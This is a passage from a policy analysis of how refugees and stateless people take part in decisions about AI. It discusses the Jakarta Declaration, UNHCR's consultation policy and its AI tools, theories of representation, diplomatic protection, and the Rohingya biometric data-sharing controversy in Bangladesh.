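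Stateless people also have their own forum, the Global Alliance to End Statelessness, which UNHCR launched in October 2024. UNHCR also runs its secretariat. In *Addressing statelessness in a changing world*, Nash (2026) reviewed the Alliance's first 15 months and counted 182 members, including 86 civil society organisations, 30 stateless-led organisations and 28 governments. Chris Nash directs the European Network on Statelessness, which sits on the Alliance's advisory committee.

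Stateless-led organisations outnumber governments in the Alliance. But only governments can grant nationality, and just three (Costa Rica, Côte d'Ivoire and the Philippines) had joined the programme for countries that seek concrete solutions. Nash credits UNHCR with consistently involving stateless people in panels and governance, but warns against putting them on podiums as examples of solutions that others designed.

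The Alliance has also lost support. The United States withdrew from its advisory committee in 2025. After heavy budget cuts, UNHCR abolished its regional posts for statelessness in Africa, the Americas, and the Middle East and North Africa, but kept those in Europe and Asia. The specialists in the abolished posts were the people most likely to notice if a new digital system shut stateless people out. Nash has the impression that statelessness work suffered more than other parts of the agency's mandate.

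### The Jakarta Declaration

A group of displaced and stateless experts tried to close the legal gap themselves. Between 2023 and 2025 they worked on a five-article declaration with academics, lawyers, aid workers and decision-makers, and more than 100 experts commented on drafts. They published the final version on 15 December 2025, the day the progress review opened. The declaration's short name comes from a meeting in Jakarta.

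The Declaration is not legally binding, and governments did not negotiate it. Its drafters have opened it for endorsement by states, international organisations, companies, donors and refugee-led organisations, but it is not clear whether any government or AI company has endorsed it. They hope it will guide decision-makers and perhaps lead to new law. The Guiding Principles on Internal Displacement are a partial precedent. Experts also drafted those principles, and African states later drew on them for a binding treaty. However, those experts had a UN mandate, which the Jakarta group lacked.

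Under Article 1, everyone with experience of forced displacement or statelessness is entitled to take part in any decision that bears on their protection and human rights, whether "directly or indirectly". This covers refugees, asylum-seekers, internally displaced people, trafficked people and stateless people, including those who never left home. It also covers people who were displaced or stateless in the past, because the effects can outlast a change of legal status. This breadth is generous and sensible, but it could also let a ministry consult only former refugees who are now citizens and hear nothing from people still waiting for a decision on their status. The commentary partly guards against this by requiring decision-makers to hear diverse parts of a community and to give compelling reasons for leaving anyone out.

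Article 2 requires decision-makers to involve displaced and stateless people from the outset, before a proposal is ready, and to respond when they make the first approach. Decision-makers must take what they hear into account, give reasons for the decision and document how they considered each contribution. According to the commentary, good faith requires that a consultation be able to lead to an outcome the decision-maker did not initially want. The article doesn't give participants a veto, and its requirements come close to what the moral argument for a hearing supports.

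Under **Article 3**, people need to know what is being decided, who will decide, when, and how their participation could affect the result. They should get this information in a language and format they can use, most likely free of charge. Authorities may withhold information for reasons such as national security, but they must identify the specific risk and cannot treat everything about displaced people as a security matter. A government that kept the impact assessments for an asylum tool secret would have to say what it was withholding and justify it.

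Article 4 requires decision-makers to pay for participation and make it safe. This can mean paying for interpreters, legal advice or travel, or funding organisations. Authorities may not use money to influence participants' opinions. Participants must be able to travel without endangering their residence status, and authorities must protect their personal and digital security. But authorities may not exclude people on the ground that taking part is dangerous, because displaced people are entitled to decide which risks to take.

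Article 5 provides for a remedy when a decision-maker ignores the other duties. Depending on the case, the remedy might be to withdraw the decision, make it again properly, apologise or pay compensation. According to the commentary, an independent body should generally hear complaints, though a small organisation could use simpler procedures.

### Whether AI value-setting meets the threshold

The commentary limits the words "directly or indirectly" in article 1 to decisions aimed specifically at the protection and human rights of displaced or stateless people, and decisions that apply to everyone but affect these people's rights differently. Read alone, the words would cover almost any public decision, much as the all-affected principle does.

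Applying this test to decisions about AI gives the following results:

| Decision | Aimed at displaced or stateless people? | Does it meet the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Using facial age estimation on asylum-seekers | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping the EU's register of asylum and migration AI closed to the public | Yes, within a general law | Yes |
| Requiring a passport or national identity document at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance | No | Probably, because refugees and stateless people often lack both |
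| Setting how readily a general-purpose assistant gives legal advice | No | Probably, if asylum-seekers depend on it more than other users do |
| Setting the assistant's tone of voice | No | No |

The first two are straightforward. Almost any AI system that a government builds for asylum or border control will qualify, and so will the rules on how officials may use it.

General decisions are harder, because someone has to show that they affect displaced people differently. A company may not know that asylum-seekers rely on its assistant for legal advice until it asks them, but the commentary's test requires it to ask only if the effect is different. Article 2 helps here because displaced people can raise the problem themselves and expect a reply. The test also covers only a few of a company's rules, so the company could consult on those without reopening the rest.

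It is less clear whether the Jakarta Declaration applies to AI companies. It places duties on "States and other decision-making authorities". Under the commentary, these include international organisations, so UN forums are covered. They also include private companies "in their relations with" displaced or stateless people, and anyone else responsible for decisions relating to them. A firm that runs an asylum-screening tool for a ministry fits this description, as does one whose chatbot an aid agency uses to answer refugees' questions. A firm that writes general rules for hundreds of millions of users, some of whom are refugees, fits it less well. A rule on disputed nationality is arguably a decision relating to stateless people, but the company could reasonably reply that the decision was about its product.

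The argument would matter only if the company had endorsed the Declaration or a government had written the Declaration's duties into law. A company that endorsed it could meet most of the first four articles by consulting before it drafts the relevant rules, publishing its reasons and paying people for their time. Article 5 would be harder, because the company would also have to let someone independent decide whether it had failed to keep its commitments.

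## How does UNHCR consult the people it serves, and does it change decisions?

UNHCR required its staff to consult displaced and stateless people long before the Jakarta Declaration. In 2024, staff consulted about 263,000 people, roughly 175 times as many as took part in PRISM. Most of these conversations were about aid and protection rather than AI, but they show what can happen to people's views after a large organisation collects them.

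### What the policy requires

The current rules are in the *Policy on Age, Gender and Diversity*, which UNHCR issued in March 2018. Its premise is that displacement and statelessness affect people differently depending on their age, gender and other characteristics, so staff need to hear from different groups. The policy binds every UNHCR office and covers refugees, asylum-seekers, internally displaced people, stateless people and those who have returned home. According to UNHCR's emergency handbook, it also applies in emergencies.

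The policy sets out ten core actions, all of them mandatory. Five are about women and girls, including a rule that women must fill half the places in leadership structures under UNHCR's authority. The other five are about data and consultation:

| Area | Aim | Mandatory minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Plans reflect each group's needs, abilities and risks | Break down all data by age, sex and, where possible, other characteristics |
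| Participation | People can "engage meaningfully", and staff consult them on protection, aid and long-term solutions | Use participatory methods at every stage of planning and delivery |
| Communication | People get timely, accurate information about their rights and UNHCR's programmes | Describe in each country strategy how staff will communicate |
| Feedback | Staff reply to feedback and correct problems where appropriate | Set up and promote feedback and complaint systems |
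| Learning | People's views continuously inform priorities and plans | Adapt programmes in response to what people say, and document it |

Accountability to affected people is the humanitarian commitment to inform, consult and answer to those who receive aid. The policy's framework for this accountability consists of these five areas and gender equality.

Some of the minimums are much weaker than the aims. An office could arguably meet the minimum on communication by writing a good paragraph in a strategy document, even if few refugees received the information. The minimum on learning is the strongest, because it requires staff to change programmes. But the policy does not expressly require staff to tell people why they rejected a proposal, as article 2 of the Jakarta Declaration would. It also gives no remedy to people whom staff fail to consult, and UNHCR's own regional directors monitor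 compliance.

In March 2025, UNHCR (2025) extended the policy to the end of 2026 and planned to consider during 2026 whether to review it. In June 2026, the agency's document database, Refworld, still listed the UNHCR (2018) text and no replacement.

### One consultation, from the questions to the reply

The most detailed evidence comes from an evaluation that UNHCR (2024) commissioned from ODI, a London think tank. Between 2020 and 2023 the researchers studied Chad, Greece, Kenya, Mexico and Thailand. They interviewed 891 displaced and stateless people, as well as 755 staff, donors, officials and partner organisations. They did not try to measure the policy's impact on people's lives, and they paid very little attention to statelessness. UNHCR's offices in Kenya and Thailand asked them to leave stateless people out, although Thailand has one of the largest reported stateless populations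 in the world.

Consultation under the policy centres on the participatory assessment, in which staff and partner organisations meet displaced people in separate groups, usually once a year, to discuss their needs, the results of existing programmes and what to do next. The Mexican operation is a useful example because the evaluation describes most of its steps, but the operation had more money and tried more new methods than most others.

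In 2022 the Mexico office had an informal group of refugees check that its questions were relevant and useful. Local offices then adapted the questions to their area. Without a check like this, staff choose the topics alone, so an asylum-seeker worried about a piece of software would probably have to raise it herself.

Staff typically hold separate discussions with women, men, girls, boys, young people, disabled people and, where it is safe, LGBTIQ+ people. Someone may describe violence at home to people in a similar position but not in a mixed meeting. But grouping people by one characteristic can overlook those who belong to several groups, and ODI's researchers found that offices rarely considered such overlaps. UNHCR staff in Mexico noticed that they had missed Indigenous people. The evaluation's example groupings don't include stateless people, so a stateless woman might join the women's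 discussion and never mention that she is stateless.

The next step is to turn the discussions into findings. UNHCR's local offices in Mexico did this themselves, which was faster than sending everything to the capital. Views can be lost at this stage if the translation is poor, the notes are rushed or nobody follows up on a question, and some people interviewed for the evaluation wanted staff to have more training in open-ended questions. Staff also hear a great deal on routine visits to camps and neighbourhoods, but the evaluators saw no systematic way of combining this information with the assessments.

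The Mexico office presented its findings to the national and local teams before they wrote their plans for 2023 and 2024, and recommended actions to include. This timing matters because findings that arrive after a plan is written can only influence the next one. Donors often earmark funds for particular purposes, so an office may be unable to fund a reasonable request. If displaced people only describe problems, staff still decide which ones to solve. The evaluation also called for displaced people to have a larger part in identifying solutions and setting priorities.

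Between assessments, people can complain or make suggestions. In Mexico, UNHCR staff log comments from boxes, phone calls, WhatsApp, email and Facebook in one database, which records what happened to each comment and how long the reply took. In Thailand's Mae La camp, the evaluators saw a complaint box beside government offices, where nobody could use it anonymously, though UNHCR later said the camp had seven others. In Kenya, staff removed an information kiosk because too many people came to it, and later installed several more. Some people said refugees avoided complaint channels for fear of reprisals. Those who did complain often got a referral to another organisation, or no answer.

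The last step is to report back. Since 2021 the Mexico office has used social media, community meetings and focus groups to explain what it heard and what it intends to do. The Greece office had started to do this and the Chad office had partly done so. Progress has been slow. An evaluation in 2010 had already criticised UNHCR for leaving communities with no assurance that anyone had acted on their views.

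### How often it changes anything

Consultation has led to some changes. After its 2021 assessment, UNHCR's Greek operation set up a Facebook page for refugees and added audio-visual material to its nine-language help website. In Chad, a 2023 review with displaced people and partner organisations helped make livelihoods a priority in the next plan. These changes are worthwhile, but in neither case did refugees persuade UNHCR to drop something it wanted to do.

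Some of the displaced people whom ODI interviewed thought the assessments were ineffective and saw no clear sign that anyone had used the results. The evaluation does not say how many held this view. It reports that staff sometimes dismissed feedback as something people had been requesting for years, such as shade for those waiting in the sun to register. Shade is cheap compared with most of what refugees ask for, so a lack of money probably doesn't fully explain why staff dismissed such requests.

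This was partly because managers had little reason to take the policy seriously. UNHCR announced it in an email to all staff and gave closer support to only a handful of countries. In the evaluation's first survey, only 15 per cent of respondents said they knew the policy very well. Ignoring it had no consequences, and some interviewees called it "toothless".

UNHCR's *Age, Gender and Diversity Accountability Report 2024* (2025) gives more recent figures. Country offices supplied them about their own work:

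| | Refugees and asylum-seekers | Internally displaced people |
|---|---|---|
| Offices reporting "extensive" support for participation | 36 of 66 (55%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Offices reporting that at least 75% of people could use safe feedback channels | 59 of 78 (76%) | 10 of 22 (45%) |

Internally displaced people also fare worse here, as they did at the Geneva meetings. UNHCR consulted 263,318 people in 122 country operations in 2024, an average of about 2,200 per operation and roughly one in 140 of the people it assisted that year. Its feedback channels had 4.3 million users, up from 2.5 million in 2023. But these figures only count the people who spoke, and UNHCR concedes that it needs to do more to make the best use of what they say.

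UNHCR also surveys people who receive cash from it. In 2024 it approached about 38,700 households in 74 countries and reported that 98 per cent were satisfied with the assistance. This is a good sign about the assistance, but it doesn't show that recipients influenced how UNHCR provides it. People who depend on the payments may also be reluctant to criticise them. An independent organisation could learn more by asking people whether they had raised anything with UNHCR, whether they got an answer, and whether anything changed as a result.

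After the evaluation, UNHCR agreed to analyse by September 2025 how the findings of participatory assessments had changed its programmes. In March 2025 it still listed this work as pending. The examples from Greece and Chad show that consultation can change decisions, but knowing how often it does would require a proper analysis.

### The funding cuts

In 2025 UNHCR had 24 per cent less funding than in 2024. It assisted 30.7 million people, 16 per cent fewer than the year before. It budgeted $2.56 billion for protection, which includes asylum procedures and work on statelessness, but spent $1.17 billion.

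These totals do not show how many consultations UNHCR cancelled or shortened, but the cuts probably affected consultation too. Even before them, the Kenya office lacked the money for its 2023 assessment. It had not held one by the time of the evaluation and was looking for a cheaper version. One staff member told ODI that budget cuts always hit community work because its results are hard to show, and that colleagues said of such work that "nobody will die". That is a fair reason to put food or medicine first, but a smaller budget also forces UNHCR to make harder choices about whom to help, and it can make those choices badly if it has stopped consulting the people affected.

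UNHCR's *Global Report 2025* (2026) still names accountability to affected people as one of five areas of strategic focus. But in its report on 2024, the agency had warned that cuts, particularly in field offices, threatened its ability to keep these commitments.

### Using AI to analyse what people say

UNHCR hopes AI will make consultation cheaper. *UNHCR AI Approach* (UNHCR, 2025), a plan from August 2025, describes a tool that would record, transcribe and translate interviews and focus groups, then analyse the anonymised text. UNHCR promises significant savings of time and money but gives no figures for this tool. By March 2025, staff had already tested AI on participatory assessments and were discussing whether to use it regularly.

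It is not clear whether they have. UNHCR's July 2026 explainer about its AI systems (UNHCR, 2026) does not mention the focus-group tool, but it describes SHAPE, an internal assistant that analyses reports and field observations. Staff used SHAPE to help draft the 2026–2029 strategy for Bangladesh and checked the data and the output themselves. A protection officer who worked on the strategy said that using SHAPE gave staff more time to sit with refugees and local people and test their assumptions.

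A model could cover far more of what people say in consultations than planners do now. If everyone UNHCR consulted in 2024 had met in groups of ten for an hour and a half, the recordings would last about 39,500 hours, and one person listening full-time would need more than 20 years to hear them. In practice, planners read summaries of summaries. A model could go through every transcript and find each mention of, say, a lost birth certificate, including those a tired note-taker would have left out.

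Transcription is harder in camps than in offices. The problems UNHCR lists include uneven audio quality, different recording devices and interpreted conversations. In Iraq, it is building a model for Sorani Kurdish because little data exists in that language. Many of the people whom other consultations miss also speak languages with little data, so the tool may work worst for them. Some may also say less if they are being recorded.

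Even with a perfect transcript, an analysis can miss concerns that few groups raise. Suppose staff hold 40 discussions in a camp. In 38 of them, people ask for more water points. In the other two, stateless women say that clerks have registered their children as citizens of a country that does not recognise them. If a model ranks topics by how many groups raised them, water will come first and the registration error may not appear at all, though it could affect the children for life. Anonymising the text could make this worse if it removes the fact that the speakers were stateless.

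Human analysts also leave out awkward minority views, and a model might do so less often. UNHCR's plan reports no test of this. In the plan, UNHCR promises that people will remain in command of its AI systems, and the 2026 explainer lists invented facts and bias as known risks. Omissions are harder to catch, because a reviewer who reads only the summary cannot see what is missing.

UNHCR could guard against this with fairly little work. The tool could list every view that only one or two groups expressed and link each one to the anonymised passage it came from. Staff could read the summary back to each group before planners use it. Before relying on the tool, they could also run it on discussions that people have already analysed by hand and count the minority views each method missed.

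### What carries over to decisions about AI

The method would solve several problems with online panels. Staff go to where people live and speak to them through interpreters, and participants don't need to read, own a telephone or have a bank account. Meeting in separate groups gives people a better chance of speaking freely. A company that wanted to know how an AI assistant should answer a Rohingya woman's question about her nationality would learn more from ten such discussions in Kutupalong than from another 1,000 online respondents.

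Other parts of UNHCR's approach would work less well for questions about AI. People can judge a water point or a cash payment from experience, but many would first need an explanation of what an AI model is and which of its rules can be changed. Staff would have to make clear that nobody's aid depends on the answers. Questions about AI would also take time from more urgent ones, so a company or ministry that wanted the answers ought to pay for the extra work.

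The larger difference is in who decides. When refugees ask UNHCR for a different kind of shelter, UNHCR can provide it. If they tell UNHCR that an asylum ministry's software misinterprets their dialect, the agency can only pass the complaint on, whatever its authority to speak for them, and its policy does not oblige the ministry to reply. Even within UNHCR, refugees' power is limited. The policy obliges staff to consult them repeatedly, which is more than any AI company has promised, but the agency makes the final decision, and refugees could not compel the Kenya office to carry out its missing assessment.

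UNHCR does control the rules of its own AI systems. It is developing the Digital Gateway, a portal where an AI assistant will guide people through registration, appointments and cash assistance. UNHCR will have to decide what the assistant tells a stateless person when a form asks for a nationality, and when it should hand a frightened user over to a human. The 2018 policy covers all of the agency's work, so staff already have a duty to consult displaced and stateless people about these rules. UNHCR has also promised to design its AI tools with them.

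## Can UNHCR or a host state speak for them?

UNHCR and host governments have access to ministers and UN meetings that refugees rarely get, so either could speak for people without the backing of a state. Refugees can tell UNHCR what they think of an asylum ministry's software, but the agency decides what to tell the ministry. Whether speaking for refugees in this way would count as representation depends on what a representative owes the people she speaks for.

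### Trustees and delegates

The American political theorist Hanna Pitkin gave the standard account of representation in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). A delegate does what the people she represents want, even when she thinks they are wrong, while a trustee does what she judges to be best for them. Pitkin thought neither description was enough alone. A representative has to use her own judgement about people's interests, but she must also respond to their wishes, and she owes them a good explanation if she goes against those wishes.

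Edmund Burke, the politician most associated with trusteeship, told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he owed them his judgement as well as his hard work. Six years later he had lost so much support that he gave up the contest for the seat. UNHCR is also a trustee, but the people it acts for did not choose it and cannot vote it out.

Four tests help to judge such a body: who authorised it, whom it answers to, whether its interests conflict with those of the people it represents, and whether they can replace it. A body that fails one test may still be fit to represent them. Young children cannot replace their parents, but most parents share their children's interests, and a court can step in when they don't. A representative that people cannot replace needs to do better on the other tests.

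### Who authorises UNHCR, and to whom it answers

UNHCR's authority comes from states. The UN General Assembly's *Statute of the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Refugees* (1950) places the High Commissioner under the Assembly's authority, with the task of providing international protection to refugees and seeking permanent solutions by "assisting governments". The Assembly elects the High Commissioner on the Secretary-General's nomination, and refugees have no vote.

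In article 35 of the 1951 Refugee Convention, states also promise to cooperate with UNHCR and to help it supervise how they apply the treaty. If a ministry's screening tool led officials to send refugees back to danger, UNHCR could tell the ministry that it was breaking the Convention, but could not make it stop. The treaty has much less bearing on a company's rule about how an AI assistant gives legal advice.

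The General Assembly first gave UNHCR responsibilities for stateless people in 1974 and extended them to stateless people everywhere in the 1990s. UNHCR is the body to which people can bring claims under the 1961 Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness. It can examine a person's claim and help present it to the right authority. This comes close to individual advocacy, but it covers only claims under that treaty, which is about nationality. UNHCR's Statute does not cover internally displaced people, so UNHCR works with them at the UN's request and with their government's consent.

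UNHCR also answers to states. More than 100 governments, including Bangladesh's, make up its Executive Committee, which approves its budget and advises the High Commissioner. Organisations led by displaced and stateless people have an advisory board but no seats on the Committee. The UN's regular budget pays only a small part of UNHCR's costs, and voluntary contributions, mostly from governments, pay the rest. The United States gave about 40 per cent in 2024. A government that dislikes UNHCR's criticism of its border software can give less the following year without explaining why.

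Displaced people can complain about UNHCR to its Inspector General, but they cannot remove the High Commissioner or give the agency's mandate to someone else.

### Where UNHCR's interests differ from refugees' interests

UNHCR often decides the cases of the people it speaks for. According to its 2025 AI plan, it holds 25,000 interviews a year to determine refugee status. It is also using AI to look for irregularities in registration, aid and resettlement records, partly to catch people who misrepresent their circumstances. There are good reasons to do this when money is short, but a refugee whom the software wrongly flagged would need someone other than UNHCR to argue their case against it.

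The same plan invites "leading technology corporations" to fund UNHCR's AI tools and lend it engineers. The agency screens its partners and promises to press them about misuse, but it may hesitate to publicly criticise the models of a company whose engineers it relies on.

In many countries UNHCR also does the work of a government. Slaughter and Crisp (2009), in *A surrogate state?*, described how the agency had acquired something like a territory (the camps), citizens (the refugees) and public services. Crisp then headed UNHCR's policy and evaluation service, so this was partly self-criticism. They argue that humanitarian agencies had to fill gaps that nobody foresaw when states designed the refugee system after the Second World War. Kagan (2011), in *'We Live in a Country of UNHCR'*, links many failures of protection to this transfer of responsibility from states to UN agencies.

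When UNHCR acts as a surrogate state, refugees are better off than they would be without services, but they have no vote in how it is run. UNHCR can stay only as long as the host government permits, so it has to protect its relationship with that government even when refugees would like it to be more confrontational.

Palestine refugees in Jordan, Lebanon, Syria, the West Bank and Gaza come under UNRWA, which the General Assembly set up in 1949. It runs schools, clinics and relief programmes, and speaks publicly about conditions there, but it does not supervise a refugee treaty. Like UNHCR, it depends on voluntary funding, and Palestine refugees do not choose its head. UNHCR can take responsibility for Palestine refugees who live elsewhere.

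### When a host state takes up a claim

A state exercises diplomatic protection when it takes up a person's claim against another state that has wronged them. Traditionally, only the person's state of nationality could do this. In 2006 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, proposed an exception in article 8 of its draft articles on diplomatic protection. A state could also act for a stateless person, or for a refugee it recognises, if that person lives lawfully and habitually in its territory both at the time of the injury and when the state presents the claim. It could not act for a refugee against the refugee's state of nationality.

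Suppose a face-matching system at a foreign airport confuses a Syrian refugee who lives in Berlin with a wanted man, and the police detain him for months. Under article 8, Germany could take up his case unless the airport was in Syria. The Commission feared too much litigation if host states could bring claims against the countries that refugees had fled. The exclusion is understandable, but it rules out the claims that matter most to many refugees.

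Article 8 permits a state to act but does not require it to. The General Assembly has never turned the draft into a treaty, and states have rarely used the idea. Under the 1951 Convention, a refugee travel document does not entitle its holder to diplomatic protection from the country that issued it.

The best-known test involved three Guantánamo Bay detainees who had lived in the United Kingdom, two of them recognised refugees. In 2006 they asked the English courts to make the government request their release. The courts refused, and regarded article 8 as a proposal that had not yet become law. In August 2007 the government changed its mind for its own reasons and asked the United States to release five former residents, but the men had no right to insist that it do so.

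Diplomatic protection also comes too late to influence the design of an AI system. A host state could raise refugees' concerns earlier, at a meeting such as the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where it already has a seat. But refugees do not authorise its government and cannot replace it. Its interests may also conflict with theirs, since it runs the asylum system, the border and often the camps.

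Bangladesh shows how much a host state's interests can differ from those of its refugees. It has sheltered the Rohingya at considerable cost, although it has joined neither the 1951 Convention nor the statelessness conventions, according to UNHCR's *Operational Overview*. But UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 Bangladesh* (2026) records that refugees there could not elect leaders in 2025 and that their organisations could not gain legal recognition. The authorities kept the border closed and turned back Rohingya who tried to cross. UNHCR intervened 871 times to prevent forced returns and secured the release of 183 people, a success rate of 21 per cent, down from 70 to 80 per cent the year before. The human rights group Fortify Rights (2026) reports that before the February 2026 election, an election official ordered the camps "sealed" and security forces stopped many refugees from leaving,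 even for medical reasons.

Bangladesh would also struggle to use article 8 because it officially calls the Rohingya "forcibly displaced Myanmar nationals". If they were Myanmar's nationals, the article would bar Bangladesh from claiming against Myanmar for them as refugees. The Gambia took Myanmar to the International Court of Justice over the Rohingya in 2019. It did not need to be the host state because it relied on the Genocide Convention, which lets any party hold another to its duties.

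### The Rohingya data case

In November 2017 Bangladesh and Myanmar agreed on a procedure for returning refugees, under which Bangladesh would send names for Myanmar to check. Bangladesh's own registration lacked details that the checks required, such as places of origin. In January 2018 Bangladesh signed a data-sharing agreement with UNHCR, and that June they began registering the refugees together. They took photographs, fingerprints and iris scans and recorded each family's origins. Refugees received a "Smart Card", which they needed for food and other aid.

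Some Rohingya protested in November 2018 because they feared Myanmar would get the data. A UNHCR official told Reuters that the exercise was "not linked to repatriation". UNHCR later said Reuters had quoted the official selectively.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) reported findings from interviews with 24 refugees and 20 others, including aid workers and lawyers. UNHCR denied wrongdoing to the researchers and in its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021), issued the day the findings came out.

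| | Human Rights Watch | UNHCR |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for consent | Only one of the 24 said staff had asked about sharing data with Myanmar | Staff asked every family separately and confirmed the answer at least twice |
| Freedom to refuse | That one man feared he would lose the card if he said no | People who refused got the same card and aid |
| Information | An English-only receipt recorded the answer, and three of the 24 could read English | Staff counselled people in their own languages |
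| Assessing the risk | UNHCR did not carry out the full assessment its policy required | It made several risk assessments and put safeguards in the agreement |

One of the three who could read English found on his way home that someone had ticked "yes" for him. UNHCR conceded that more thorough counselling might have helped in some cases.

The 24 interviews cannot show how often this happened, because 21 of the refugees were on lists of people Myanmar had cleared for return and so were not a typical sample. UNHCR held the consent records but did not say how many people had refused. By early 2021, when about 880,000 Rohingya refugees lived in Bangladesh, the government had sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names with biometric data, though some early lists predated UNHCR's data. That total is consistent with nearly everyone agreeing freely, even during protests against the exercise, but also with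 staff ticking the box without asking.

UNHCR had a serious reason for collecting the data. Myanmar denies that the Rohingya belong there, and most have no papers to prove otherwise, so a record of where they lived could support their right to return. A conscientious trustee might well have judged the data worth the risk. However, UNHCR's own handbook warns against linking registration for aid with registration for return, because people may think they have to accept both. UNHCR replied that it was only checking who was eligible to return, but that distinction would have meant little to someone who needed the card to get food.

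Myanmar had cleared about 42,000 people to return by 2021. All 21 people on the lists whom Human Rights Watch interviewed had gone into hiding in other camps. Bangladesh had not forced anyone to return, and UNHCR said its monitoring had found no harm, but it is fair to count weeks in hiding as harm.

### What followed in Bangladesh

The lists remained in use after Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 from the government that first received them. By the end of July 2026, according to Reuters' *Myanmar confirms nearly 309,000 Rohingya in Bangladesh, says security issues delaying repatriation* (2026), the authorities had checked part of a list of 828,824 names. They had confirmed 308,797 people as former residents, failed to verify 113,507, and labelled 4,241 as involved in terrorism. This list is almost exactly as long as the one from 2021, so it probably contains much of the same data.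 Myanmar calls repatriation a strictly bilateral matter with Bangladesh, which leaves the Rohingya out of the talks.

UNHCR and Bangladesh extended biometric registration to refugees who had arrived in the early 1990s. Some 300 to 400 families refused and lost food aid, cooking fuel and access to camp clinics, according to The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025). UNHCR answered that the families could still register at any time and that it had to guard against the diversion of aid. In a statement published by Biometric Update, it also said that it does not share Rohingya biometric data with Myanmar. That may be literally true, since in the earlier case Bangladesh sent Myanmar the data.

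The refugees also objected to Bangladesh's plans for the database. In March 2025, *Rohingya Reject UNHCR-Bangladesh Biometric Data Agreement, Fear Persecution* (2025), published by the Rohingya-run outlet Rohingya Khobor, reported strong opposition to an agreement with the Election Commission, which wanted the data to keep refugees off the voter roll. Community leaders demanded immediate talks. According to bdnews24.com's *Bangladesh EC yet to access 'Rohingya database', raising concerns over fake IDs* (2025), the Commission still had no access by August, but the government was planning to give access to another ministry.

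The arrangement for 2026 goes further. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* lists seven Bangladeshi bodies that will see the data through a new government database, including the home ministry, the passport department and the Election Commission. UNHCR says this will bring benefits such as legal SIM cards. Anyone who refuses to let UNHCR and the government process their data may lose their registration, and with it protection and aid.

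Some safeguards have improved. UNHCR's *Privacy Notice* is now in Rohingya and Burmese as well as English. It says that neither UNHCR nor Bangladesh will give Myanmar anyone's data unless UNHCR judges conditions suitable for return and the person has decided to go. That is much stricter than a ticked box about eligibility. But it relies on Bangladesh's assurances, and UNHCR cannot take back the names that Myanmar already has.

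By August 2026 the Bangladeshi government had connected the Rohingya database to its national identity server, which automatically compares fingerprints. Prothom Alo's *Bangladeshi Mizanur faces passport complications after registering at refugee camp for relief* describes a 21-year-old citizen whose father had registered the family for aid in 2017. The passport office turned him away because his fingerprints matched a refugee record. About 1,000 people have applied to leave the database. A Rohingya refugee with an equally wrong record could not ask a local elected representative to take up the case, as Mizanur could.

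### What UNHCR has said about AI

In its 2023 submission to the Global Digital Compact talks, UNHCR asked that laws on AI contain no exemptions that weaken safeguards in asylum, immigration and border control. It wanted bans where the risk was unacceptable, and more research on using AI to decide whether someone is a refugee, a national or stateless. It also argued that companies that develop general-purpose AI bear extra responsibility when others use their systems in asylum or border control.

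These are strong positions, and some would be unwelcome to donors such as the EU, whose register of asylum and border systems is closed. The submission also criticised digital policies for assuming that everyone is a citizen, and asked for refugees, stateless people and internally displaced people to help make online platforms more accountable. Its section on AI reports no consultation with these groups.

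The 2025 plan bases UNHCR's advocacy on its supervisory role under the 1951 Convention. UNHCR promises to write guidance for states on AI in asylum procedures, to flag uses that put displaced or stateless people at high risk, and to press for their participation throughout the life of an AI system. It also promises to encourage meetings between these groups and technology companies, and to contribute to the Global Dialogue. The plan sets no deadlines and does not commit UNHCR to publish what it tells governments in private.

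UNHCR's public message before the July 2026 meetings in Geneva was mostly about its own projects. Its press release for that week's AI for Good summit, *AI can help protect forcibly displaced* (2026), describes forecasts of displacement in Somalia and better management of medicine stocks in Tanzania. It warns of deepfakes but does not mention the Global Dialogue or governments' use of age estimation or dialect tests on asylum-seekers. UNHCR offered its head of innovation for interviews at the summit, and in May it had helped five young refugee innovators attend an AI summit in Nairobi. It is unclear what UNHCR contributed to the Dialogue itself.

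### The case for a trustee

UNHCR knows a great deal about how asylum systems fail. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the government's plan to send asylum-seekers to Rwanda was unlawful, relying heavily on UNHCR's evidence about Rwanda's treatment of refugees. UNHCR gave evidence against the policy even though the United Kingdom was one of its donors. Few refugee-led organisations could have assembled records of that kind from several countries. Assessing an asylum ministry's AI system could require similar evidence, especially if each applicant sees only her own refusal.

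UNHCR can also get into meetings that refugees cannot attend because they lack a passport or visa, and it can raise a case privately with a minister. The 183 people released in Bangladesh needed someone to call the border guards that day, and an elected refugee council without access would have helped them less.

Some people cannot safely speak for themselves in public. A Rohingya man told Human Rights Watch that his name was on both a Myanmar list of suspected militants and a list of people cleared for return, and he suspected a trap. He could hardly criticise Myanmar or his host government at a public meeting. A trustee can pass on what he says without naming him. It can also speak for young children, people in detention, and those who have not yet fled but will later face a system that a ministry is designing now.

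A trustee can do all this without presenting its own judgement as the refugees' opinion. In 2018 UNHCR could have told Bangladesh that many Rohingya objected to sending their data to Myanmar, but that UNHCR itself thought the records might help them return. By Pitkin's standard, it should then have explained its reasons to the protesters and left anyone who still disagreed off the lists. UNHCR maintains that people were free to refuse, but it has not published how many did.

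## Whom do refugee-led organisations represent?

Unlike most of UNHCR's leaders, the people who run a refugee-led organisation have been displaced themselves, but other refugees may never have chosen them. Many of these organisations began when a few refugees tried to fix a local problem. A group that started a school in Kampala may later be invited to speak for refugees in Geneva. It is then fair to judge the group by the same four tests as UNHCR, starting with who authorised it and whom it answers to.

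### What counts as refugee-led

Under UNHCR's *Definition* (2023), a refugee-led organisation is any organisation or group in which people with direct experience of forced displacement "play a primary leadership role", and whose stated aims and activities focus on the needs of refugees or related communities. The group can be informal, unregistered or entirely online. Its leaders can be asylum-seekers, refugees or former refugees, so a group run by people who became Canadian citizens years ago would qualify. UNHCR lists organisations led by stateless people separately. *Defining refugee-led organisations* (Harley, 2023) reported concerns about UNHCR's commitment to working inclusively with the groups it was defining.

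The definition of a refugee-led organisation doesn't require it to have members, hold elections or consult anyone. That is reasonable for a local group that teaches children or hands out food, and most refugee-led organisations are of this kind. National associations, such as RELON in Uganda, bring these groups together. An association's members can hold it to account, but they are organisations, not refugees in general.

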